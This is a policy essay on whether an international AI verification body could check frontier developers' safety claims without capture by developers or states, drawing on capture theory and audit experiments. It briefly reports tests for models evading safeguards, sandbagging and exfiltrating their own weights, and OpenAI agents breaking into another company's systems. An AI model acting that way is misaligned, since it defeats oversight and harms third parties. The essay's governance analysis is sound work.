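# Can an international AI body verify developers' claims without being captured by them?

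## What neutral verification requires and which bodies attempt it

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, make many safety claims, such as that they tested a model, guard it against theft and supervise their own staff's use of it. Outsiders mostly have to take these claims on trust. An international verification body would check them on behalf of many countries, roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks what states declare about nuclear material. No such body exists for AI. It would need money, expert staff and access to models, and the developers and their home governments control much of all three, so it is fair to doubt whether it could stay neutral.

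Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, pointed out in July 2026 that British and American government institutes already test frontier models by agreement with the developers, and asked why the other 191 states should go without that assurance. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also makes a strategic case for verification, arguing that rival powers would have less cause to race if they could check claims about each other's AI.

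### Checking one claim

A developer might claim that it tested a model for dangerous capabilities before its staff used it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a similar claim in 2026 in its system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. For 24 hours the company kept the first deployable version out of internal tools in which a model acts on its own, such as its coding agent, and let only a small group try it. Staff from several teams ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. They checked whether the model could evade safeguards, whether it was deliberately underperforming in tests of dangerous capabilities, and whether it would try to smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also replayed a week of real internal coding requests. Research leaders then reviewed a single recommendation and lifted the block.

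All of that comes from Anthropic. An outsider who wanted to confirm it would have to check each term in the claim. For "this model", they would need to establish that the version staff went on to use was the one the team tested, or close enough for the results to apply. For "tested", they would need the logs and the full results, including the unflattering ones, and should rerun some of the tests. For "dangerous capabilities", they would need to judge whether the tests were hard enough to bring out what the model can do. For "used", they would need a list of every route by which employees or automated systems could run the model, since a block on one tool leaves the others open.

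The word "before" makes the claim hard to verify because it implies a negative, that nobody used the model this way earlier. Only a complete record of who had access and when comes close to proving this. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists the uneven burden of proof for negative claims among the main difficulties of checking AI agreements.

Outsiders can see very little of what a verifier would need to check. Developers run their best models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that testing the public product reveals nothing about deployments that never became public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) groups what an assessor needs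 into infrastructure (monitoring systems, test environments, the internal models themselves), people (interviews, demonstrations, message channels) and documents (test results, agent logs, incident reports). An assessor with only the documents could check whether the company's paperwork is consistent, which is much less than verifying its claims.

Existing law helps a little. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks them to describe how a model has been used to develop or oversee other models. But Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) found in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither text specifies what information about internal deployments developers must disclose.

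Anthropic itself reported that the 24-hour testing period did not test the model hard enough on long-running tasks, and that the most worrying behaviours were discovered only afterwards, during monitored internal use. A verifier could have correctly confirmed that the testing took place, and the public would still have had only modest reason for reassurance.

### Verification, evaluation, audit and scientific assessment

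Because a true claim about a model does not mean the model is safe, this report distinguishes between verification, evaluation and auditing. Verification here means a check by an outsider that a claim about an AI system or a developer's conduct is true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly, as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and reserves evaluation for measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. It defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's records, technology and claims by a qualified party, who then gives assurance that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An audit usually includes both verification and evaluation.

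In the Mythos case, a verifier would check whether the 24-hour test happened as described. An evaluator would test what the model can do, regardless of what the company had claimed. An auditor would examine both, and whether the company's process for deciding to lift the block was sound. In a scientific assessment, experts review the available research on the technology as a whole and report what the field knows. They don't need inside access to any company, but they cannot determine whether a particular company kept a particular promise.

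Diplomats use "verification" in a slightly different sense. Krawec (2026) defines it in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* as the process of confirming that actors comply with rules they have agreed to. Harack and colleagues describe a Prover, the state that tries to show its compliance, and a Verifier, the state that weighs the evidence. An international body would probably have to do both kinds of verification, since its members would be states while most of the evidence would be held by companies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board added the condition that verification should not compromise the AI system's security or the developer's proprietary information, which makes the job harder.

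Verification comes in degrees. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", ranked by how much the auditor has to take on the company's word. At level 4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current practice at level 1 and judge levels 3 and 4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Even an honest verifier in 2026 would therefore have to trust the developer about a good deal.

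### Neutrality, and two kinds of capture

A verifier is neutral if, on the same evidence, it would reach the same finding whoever stood to gain or lose by it. Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees instead of the public's. This can happen without bribery or even bad faith. An evaluator who softens a finding because she hopes the developer will give her access again next year is already partly captured.

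The two likely captors of an international AI body are developers and states. Developers can reward or punish a verifier through fees, jobs and access to models. States can do so through budgets, appointments, security clearances and export law. The most important state is a developer's home state, which has legal authority over the company and can forbid it to share its models with anyone.

Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the US government used that power in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. According to Accascina, the White House also decided who got access back, beginning with about a hundred American institutions. Such an order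 would apparently have shut out an inspectorate with staff from thirty countries, even if Anthropic had wanted it to stay.

Brundage and colleagues rightly ask for auditors "free from commercial or political influence", but the two influences need separate treatment because reducing one can increase the other. If government money replaces developers' fees, the governments that contribute most gain influence over the body. If inspectors have a legal right of entry, they no longer need companies' goodwill, but they depend on a state that can decline to enforce that right.

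### Five questions of independence

Neutrality is hard to observe because it concerns how people would judge under pressure. Independence is easier to observe because it consists of arrangements anyone can look up: who pays the verifier, who supplies its staff, who grants access, who controls publication, and who can end its work.

A verifier that depends on one client's fees has a reason to please that client. This problem arises under an issuer-pays arrangement, in which the party being assessed chooses and pays the verifier. The White House's AI accord with six technology companies seems to be heading that way. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed in December 2026 to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, standard terms that stop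 companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay. One alternative is a pooled fund, in which a separate administrator collects money from many payers and assigns the evaluators. International organisations more often rely on assessed contributions, the dues that member states must pay under an agreed scale. Under that model, the concern is influence by the state that pays the most, rather than by the company.

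A verification body's staff bring loyalties and expectations with them. Seconded staff, who work for the body but remain employed by a government or company, know that their employer will decide on their next promotion. Staff hired directly have a similar problem if they hope to work for a developer later. This is why Brundage and colleagues call for cooling-off periods when people move between industry and audit jobs in either direction.

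What a verifier can find depends on its access. Developers reportedly tend to grant access through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can substantially influence the timing and scope of the work. An outsider who tests only what the company provides may do honest work and still miss something important. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers grant evaluators' requests by default, refusing only for a specific reason that they must share.

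Neutral verification also requires publication, because a finding that the developer can suppress protects nobody outside the company. Some redaction is reasonable, since a report that described a weakness in detail could help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues would let the developer redact sensitive information under a narrow rule, leave editorial control with the evaluator, and have the evaluator state whether the redactions affect the conclusions. A member government of an international body could want the same power to redact on national security grounds, and outsiders would find its reasons harder to test than a developer's.

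The power to end a verifier's work threatens all its other protections. A company can let a contract lapse, and a government can withdraw from a treaty or stop paying. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was "unilaterally committing" to host outside evaluators. This was a real step, but Anthropic can also withdraw the commitment without anyone else's agreement.

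A good answer to one of these questions does not make up for a bad answer to another. A verifier with a large endowment and incorruptible staff still depends on the developer if the developer can revoke its access.

### Which bodies exist, and what they may demand

The United Nations has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its co-chairs, Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, presented a preliminary report at a UN press briefing shortly before the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel carries out scientific assessment in the sense above, but it does not inspect companies.

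The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test frontier models under voluntary agreements, often with permission to test them before public release. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding problems that developers then addressed. An international network lets national institutes like these compare methods, but it does not give them the right to enter laboratories abroad.

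The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the one backed by law. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). By November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Although the Commission acts for 27 countries, it is better described as the regulator of one large market than as an international inspector, and its power over a developer depends on whether the developer wants to sell there.

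Private evaluators gain access to developers by invitation. Their most ambitious work is done by embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks in March 2026. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, a research group, spent six days at OpenAI after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Law is beginning to create demand for outside assessors. Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year for an independent audit, but the developers choose the auditor.

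No international body appears to have gained a right to inspect a frontier developer by early December 2026. The closest step so far is a request made on 22 September, when leaders and ministers of 21 countries, with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crossed agreed thresholds. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not among them, as Stanciuc noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The Commission has kept pushing despite American resistance, according to Uuk in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a French-led declaration in November, but Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes it as a non-binding text about sharing information.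 The UN General Assembly's next informal discussion was due on 15 December, with another Global Dialogue to follow in May 2027.

### Why AI is a hard case

Inspectors have coped with secretive industries before, so it is worth being specific about what makes this one difficult.

Only a few companies have the computing power and tools to build frontier models. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers this an advantage because a verification system needs fewer players to agree. But each refusal also does more damage, since a verifier that loses access to one developer loses a large part of its field. Most of the developers are in the United States and China, and in Accascina's judgement neither country shows much appetite for letting a multilateral body into its laboratories. He adds that the same looked true of nuclear safeguards in 1953, four years before the IAEA began work.

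Few people can do this work, and a new international body would be hiring from the same small pool as existing evaluators. According to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its new powers took effect. At OpenAI, the METR and Redwood investigators had so much material to review that they gave substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable.

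Inspection can expose secrets that are valuable and sometimes dangerous, so a developer can sincerely fear for its trade secrets and a government for its security. Harack and colleagues describe a transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that would demonstrate compliance may leave a state less secure. Arms inspectors have used managed access, rules that let the inspected party shield its secrets while still answering the inspector's question. AI adds a scientific difficulty, because many properties of frontier models are hard to verify directly even for the people who built them. A developer could give inspectors full access and still be unable to prove that its model has no hidden capability.

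Finally, developers constantly change their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They would attach explicit conditions to each finding, so that it lapses when the conditions no longer hold. Charnock and colleagues go further and want embedded assessment to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The technical reasoning is good, but the verifier's staff would spend months or years in the developer's offices, relying on its engineers for help.

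## Theories of regulatory capture

Scholars have debated for more than fifty years how closeness between an overseer and an industry leads to leniency. Most of them wrote about national regulators that set prices or license firms, not bodies that check claims. The mechanisms they describe still apply fairly well to verification, because each depends on something the overseer wants and the industry can supply.

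### Regulation as an exchange of favours

The modern theory begins with *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) by the Chicago economist George Stigler. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and have it run mainly for their own benefit. The state can tax, forbid and compel, and an industry can buy the use of those powers with the votes and resources, such as campaign money, that political parties need. A small group with a lot at stake will organise to do this, while members of the public each lose so little that few of them find out what is going on.

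Stigler's leading example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have pleased the oil industry just as much, but new refiners would have entered the industry to claim a share of it. He therefore predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control the entry of rivals.

George Stigler's own tests gave his theory mixed support. As it predicted, American states in the early 1930s set looser weight limits for lorries where farmers owned many of them and where railways mostly ran long hauls, on which lorries competed poorly. His study of when states began to license eleven occupations fitted the theory less well: more than half of the statistical effects were not significant, and he admitted that the results were "not robust". He said the theory would be contradicted if a group with large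 benefits and low costs of political action lost to a group with smaller benefits and higher costs. A strict verification regime imposed on a handful of rich AI developers, against their wishes and for the sake of a scattered public, would look like such a case.

Stigler's theory predicts that developers will welcome a verifier whose audits are too expensive for smaller rivals. However, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that technology firms have rarely lobbied for regulation as a barrier to competitors. But regulation can create such a barrier even when no one lobbies for it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of the Dodd-Frank banking reforms, whose compliance costs drove many smaller American banks out of business. An honest and demanding AI audit could entrench the largest developers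 in the same way, so their gaining from it would not show that they had captured the auditor.

A retrospective in ProMarket, an online magazine on economics and politics, lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article, and I think most readers today would agree.

His remedy has held up better. He thought it was useless to preach to commissioners who favoured the railways, and that reformers had to change who supported the commission politically and reward its members on some basis unrelated to what they did for the carriers.

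### Paying an informed agency to keep quiet

Stigler's bargain is mostly between industries and politicians. Laffont and Tirole put the agency at the centre in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988; journal version 1991). Their model has three levels. A firm knows whether its technology is efficient or inefficient. A legislature sets the firm's payments and sees its costs, but cannot tell whether high costs come from inefficient technology or too little effort. An agency investigates the technology for the legislature and finds either proof of which type it is or nothing. The agency can hide proof but cannot forge it.

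An efficient firm profits by passing for an inefficient one, because it can then match the inefficient firm's costs with less effort and collect the same payment. If the agency has proof that the technology is efficient, the firm will gladly pay it to report that the search turned up nothing. The legislature prevents this deal if

(1 + λ)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ Φ

Here s₁ is what the agency earns by handing over the proof, s₀ is what it earns by reporting nothing, and Φ is the extra profit the firm keeps if the proof stays hidden. λ is the waste in paying off an agency, such as the legal risk. Suppose hiding the proof is worth $6 million to the firm, and each dollar of benefit to the agency costs the firm $1.50. The legislature must then pay the agency at least $4 million more for handing over the proof than for reporting nothing.

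That is expensive, so the legislature also reduces Φ by giving the firm a weaker incentive to cut costs, which makes less of its profit depend on the agency's report. Under the best such scheme, nobody pays a bribe, but the possibility of capture still harms the public because it leads to blunter rules. The absence of bribes is therefore no evidence against the model. The model would be in doubt if overseers with much to gain from a firm produced damaging proof as often as overseers with nothing to gain.

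For AI, the theory is most useful for interpreting reports that find no problem. The verifier may have searched well, searched badly, or found a problem and kept quiet, and outsiders cannot tell which. Paying for adverse findings is harder to apply to AI. It works in the theoretical model because the agency cannot forge proof, but tests for dangerous capabilities in AI systems leave room for judgement, and an evaluator paid for each adverse finding would probably report too many.

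Laffont and Tirole thought cash bribes were uncommon and the hope of a future job much more pervasive. They quote J. Ronald Fox, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who warned that a procurement officer who controlled contractors too firmly might damage his chances of a second career. On this account of the revolving door, the harm occurs before the official changes jobs, and officials should be more lenient towards likely employers in their last years in post. The theory would be weakened if companies preferred to hire the toughest inspectors, perhaps because those inspectors know best what others look for, since ambition would then encourage rigour.

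In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) weigh the benefit of closing the revolving door between regulators and industry, which deters capture, against the career opportunities that experts lose. This drawback would be serious for an AI verifier because few people can do its work.

### Overload, borrowed expertise and culture

An industry can also defeat an overseer by handing over too much information. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this "information capture" in a 2010 article, which *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites in its study of public comments. Officials who receive more material than they can assess scrutinise less of it. If the theory is right, scrutiny should get worse as the amount of material grows, and adding competent reviewers should reveal problems that a smaller team missed. If a small team and a large one reached the same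 findings from the same material, overload would be a poor explanation for leniency. AI investigations produce enormous amounts of material even without bad intent, as METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI.

Perhaps more often, capture occurs because the overseer knows too little and has to ask the industry for help. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes policymakers who recognise their own ignorance and turn to the dominant technology companies, which have interests of their own. von Knebel, in a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, adds that higher private salaries make it hard for regulators to recruit specialists. This dependence can distort a regulator's judgement without any payment. *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) models capture in terms of how information passes from firm to regulator.

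In James Kwak's theory of cultural capture, a captured overseer may sincerely believe she is serving the public. Kwak set out the theory in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, where he tried to explain why American financial regulators had come to see deregulation as good policy. According to ProMarket, he argued that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group and of people with high status. His third mechanism is relationships, because it is harder to be severe with someone you know. Evaluators and AI developers have many such social ties, and an embedded evaluator would keep forming more.

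The theory of cultural capture predicts that inspectors will drift towards the industry's view as contact increases, even if they have nothing material to gain. This is difficult to test. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak (2013) said the hard part of writing the chapter was telling cultural capture apart from "plain old ideology", and in a later post, *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he fully conceded the problem of proving that it happens. A reasonable test would compare inspectors who had the same pay and prospects but had spent different lengths of time on site. If those who had stayed longer were no more lenient, that would count against the theory. *Cultural capture among regulators*, a systematic review of 39 studies, offers 33 behavioural indicators for such research, which suggests that much of the measuring remains to be done.

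### When leniency pays: an illustration

A small calculation shows how some of these pressures interact. All the figures are invented. Suppose an evaluator's future business with a developer is worth V, and an adverse report would lose it with probability q. A lenient report would protect the business, but with probability d somebody exposes the leniency, which costs the evaluator L in lost reputation and other clients. If the evaluator cares only about money, leniency pays when

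qV > dL

Suppose a developer's business is worth $10 million to an evaluator (V), and an honest report has a 50% chance of losing it (q). A lenient report has a 10% chance of being exposed (d), which would cost the evaluator $20 million in penalties (L). The expected cost of honesty is then $5 million and that of leniency is $2 million, so leniency is more profitable. Honesty becomes more profitable once the chance of exposure exceeds 25%. At 30%, for example, the expected penalty for leniency is $6 million.

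The other remedy is to have a third party assign the evaluator. If the developer has no say in who gets the next job, the evaluator cannot lose it by writing an adverse report, so q falls to zero and the evaluator gains nothing from leniency, even if the chance of exposure is unchanged. This is a version of Stigler's advice about the railway commissioners. Studies of credit ratings and an experiment in Gujarat, India, provide evidence on how well such changes work in practice.

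If the evaluator is a charity that takes no money from developers, V can stand for the value of access instead of fees. Testing an unreleased model brings the charity research it can publish, donors who want to fund important work, and staff who want to do it. If all this is worth $6 million and an adverse report would end it with probability 0.5, the charity's expected loss from honesty is $3 million. The expected penalty for leniency is only $2 million, so the charity still does better by being lenient. Having an outside body assign the evaluator does not help either, unless the developer also loses the power to turn the evaluator away.

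Control over access also affects the other side of the inequality. A lenient report is most likely to come to light when somebody else sees the same evidence, so a developer that admits one evaluator at a time, under a confidentiality agreement, keeps d low. Giving a second team the same access would raise d.

The calculation leaves out conscience and professional pride, which matter a great deal to many evaluators. It also treats leniency as a yes-or-no choice, but a captured report would more likely differ from an honest one by slightly softer wording and a test that nobody ran.

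### A body with several masters

An international body would face pressure from companies, their home states and its other members all at once. Suppose a developer's access is worth $6 million to the body, and an adverse report would end that access with probability 0.5. The developer's home state pays $20 million in dues and would stop paying after such a report with probability 0.2. The body's expected loss from an adverse report is then $3 million from the developer and $4 million from the home state. If leniency has a 0.3 chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the body $20 million, the expected penalty for leniency is $6 million. The body could withstand pressure from either the developer or the home state alone, but their combined pressure of $7 million exceeds that penalty.

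A rival state could counter the pressure for leniency, but it could also create the opposite bias. If it would withdraw $10 million in dues with probability 0.3 after a favourable report, the expected cost of leniency rises by $3 million, and honesty about a dangerous model beats leniency by $9 million to $7 million. However, the rival might also punish a favourable report on a safe model, which would put the body under pressure to find fault where there was none.

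Opposed interests can reinforce each other. Laffont and Tirole added a second lobby to their model, residents who suffer from the firm's pollution. When the legislature lacks the agency's proof, it gives the firm weaker incentives, and output falls. The residents like the lower output and the efficient firm likes the profit it keeps, so both want the agency to withhold findings, though different ones. The firm's profit rises as the residents' lobby grows stronger. Laffont and Tirole called the two groups "objective accomplices", but cautioned that the result relies heavily on the assumption that production is essential, so that the legislature cannot shut the firm down.

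Two rival home states could end up in a similar position if each had developers to protect and preferred an inspectorate that reported little about any developer. Neither would object to an "inconclusive" finding. Countries without frontier developers would resemble the consumers in the model, who benefit from the truth and so have no reason to pay for silence. They would therefore have little influence over an agency that the home states want to reward for silence.

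The analogy has a serious gap. Laffont and Tirole assumed a benevolent legislature above the agency, which they acknowledged was an oversimplification. An international body would answer to its member states, including the home states of the companies it checked. Groups other than developers and governments also have an interest. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists lawyers, media companies, universities and the healthcare industry among the groups that AI threatens and that might try to sway a central regulator.

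### How AI companies influence policy

The best direct evidence on these channels in AI comes from interviews about American policy. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. They spoke to congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Four of the interviews were in the EU and the UK, and no interviewee then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The researchers showed interviewees a table of possible mechanisms and asked which mattered most. Two researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

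Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews. For example, companies told officials that regulation would make America lose a race with China, or published voluntary safety policies that became the starting point for regulation. Thirteen interviewees named advocacy, which ranged from private meetings to salon dinners. Ten named the capture of academia, nine named information management (mostly withholding facts about models), seven named status, and seven named the capture of the media. Only four considered donations and gifts currently important, and only one discussed information overload.

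These counts show what well-placed people mentioned after seeing a list, so they are weak evidence of how much each channel changes policy. The sample was small, and the interviews took place before the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing any regulation of general-purpose AI. Still, the channels mentioned most often leave no payment to trace. The academic channel especially resembles a verifier's predicament, because university researchers often depend on companies for the computing power to study large models, and one interviewee thought this steered them towards work useful to the supplier.

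The interviews also conflict with Stigler's theory in one respect. Most interviewees worried that industry would obtain weak rules or none, and only three discussed using regulation against competitors. Most did not think that American AI policy had been captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it was, though many interviewees were uneasy about the industry's influence.

### How anyone could prove it

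Carpenter and Moss (2014) strongly defend that caution in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complaining that people see capture behind almost every regulatory failure. Scholars have long cited an 1892 letter as evidence of capture. In it, Richard Olney, a railway lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to satisfy the public's demand for supervision while that supervision remained almost entirely nominal, and to come round to the railways' view as it aged. As Carpenter and Moss note, the letter shows what one observer with a stake in the matter predicted, not what the commission did.

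Carpenter and Moss are equally critical of inferring a regulation's purpose from who gained by it, a habit they trace to Stigler. Every regulation moves money around, so someone always gains. They ask anyone alleging capture to give an account of the public interest that others could challenge, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have caused an appreciable part of it. They hold claims of cultural capture to the same standard. Even in the regulation of American airlines, which they consider the closest thing to a proven case, they find evidence of the industry's influence elusive.

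Their caution can also be used politically. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* praises the book as rich, but predicts that it will have the most influence among people who use it to support political arguments without reading it.

Carpenter and Moss's requirement of intent is more useful for accusing someone of capture than for designing a verifier. In the leniency calculation, the evaluator softens her report because she can guess what would happen otherwise, even if the developer does nothing. Carpenter and Moss would not call that capture, but the public would still be misled. Their first requirement, however, is easier to meet for a verifier than for most regulators. People disagree about what airline fares should be, but whether a company ran a test before deploying a model is a question of fact, and a second team with the same evidence can check the first team's answer.

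Carpenter and Moss also argue that capture comes in degrees. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or entirely replaced. A verifier that tones down some findings but still reports facts that nobody else could obtain is worth repairing. A verifier that quiets the demand for supervision without supplying any, as Olney hoped the railway commission would, is worse than no verifier, because people would trust models that nobody had properly checked.

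## Experiments and statistics on who pays the inspector

If evaluators soften their reports because honest ones would lose them business, changing who hires and pays them should change what they report. Economists have tested this on factory inspectors and bond raters, but apparently not yet on AI evaluators. Most of these studies found that inspectors write flattering reports when the party they inspect picks and pays them. It is less clear which part of that arrangement needs to change.

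### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory hires and pays its own auditor. The rules limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

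In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to run an experiment on all 473 plants subject to this kind of audit in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules for two years, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors.

The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
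- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

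Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, which showed how honest ordinary audits were. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boilers, but the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73% falling between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. A narrow pass was less likely to attract attention than an easy one. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings.

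Under the new rules that figure fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules, so it is unlikely that the scheme succeeded merely by attracting more honest auditors. But some cheating continued. At plants under the new rules, 39% of the auditors' particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

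About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant). This estimate is less certain than the one for false reports. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the gap, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

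The proportion of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the ones furthest above it. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished offenders. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than one and a half times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded ten times the limit. Honest reports changed behaviour where they were likely to lead to punishment. An international AI body that could not punish developers might obtain equally honest reports but see much less change in what developers do.

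### Which of the four changes worked?

Nobody can tell from the experiment what effect each part of the new rules had on its own, because every plant under them got the whole package. The sample was too small to test each part on a separate group.

Duflo and colleagues also argue that some of the parts would have failed alone. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can keep the higher pay or hand some of it back to the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with occasional checks. Paying auditors from a central pool does not stop plants from shopping for a lenient one, and an assigned auditor whose fee does not cover the cost of measuring will still make up numbers.

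There is some weaker evidence on two parts of the new rules, accuracy pay and repeat checks. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling as the plants became cleaner, but when accuracy pay began, it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Auditors apparently reported more truthfully once their income depended on it. Repeat checks also seem to have had a separate effect. Towards the end, the colleges began checking plants under the old rules too, and auditors who had recently had such a check reported more accurately at those plants. The researchers randomised neither comparison, and they call the second one tentative.

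The Gujarat researchers had no similar evidence for random assignment or central payment. This matters for AI because reformers most readily borrow these two parts. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), for example, proposes a pooled fund that would select and pay the assessors. Such a fund may well be a good idea, but the Gujarat results support it only in combination with repeat checks and, probably, pay for accuracy.

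### Choosing the auditor and paying the auditor

Laboratory experiments can test separately the changes that the Gujarat experiment had to make all at once. In *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) set up experimental markets and varied who could hire and fire the auditor. When investors held that power instead of the company's managers, auditors violated their independence significantly less often and the markets produced more total value.

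A more recent experiment separates hiring the auditor from paying the auditor. Pensamiento and Valdés, in *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, studied audits that companies commission to check working conditions and other practices at their suppliers. Some participants played firms, each secretly either good or bad, and others played auditors. An auditor saw imperfect evidence about a firm, a set of plates with some damaged, and then reported the firm as good or bad. The firm earned more from a good report, whether or not it was accurate. An accurate report earned money for a non-profit organisation, which represented the public.

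In one version of the game, firms chose and paid their auditors. In another, firms paid auditors whom the computer had matched to them at random. In the third, they did neither. Pensamiento and Valdés ran the experiment twice, and being chosen was worth half as much to an auditor the second time. The online appendix gives the proportion of favourable reports:

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
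| Firm chooses and pays the auditor | 74% | 69% |
| Firm only pays | 60% | 64% |
| Firm does neither | 64% | 62% |

Auditors whom the firm paid but did not choose were no more lenient than auditors it did not pay. Those it both paid and chose were more lenient, especially when the evidence against the firm was strong. In the second study, the overall difference in leniency was small enough to be due to chance. But when the evidence pointed to a bad firm, auditors the firm had chosen still called it good 42% of the time, compared with about 20% for other auditors.

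Firms that could choose their auditor tended to pick those who gave favorable reports. They could see how auditors had reported in earlier rounds, and auditors who had given favorable reports more than 80% of the time won the more profitable client in 65% of rounds, compared with 34% to 42% for stricter auditors.

The experiment also offers some evidence on what lenient auditors think. Kwak's theory of cultural capture describes overseers who sincerely come to share the industry's view. Pensamiento and Valdés asked their auditors how likely the firm was to be good, and found no sign that being chosen made them think better of it. These auditors knew that the firm was probably bad and reported it as good anyway, and the effect was strongest among those who said they felt an obligation to the firm. This does little to refute Kwak's theory, because the participants were about 20 years old and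 took part in a single session, while cultural capture is supposed to build up over years of contact.

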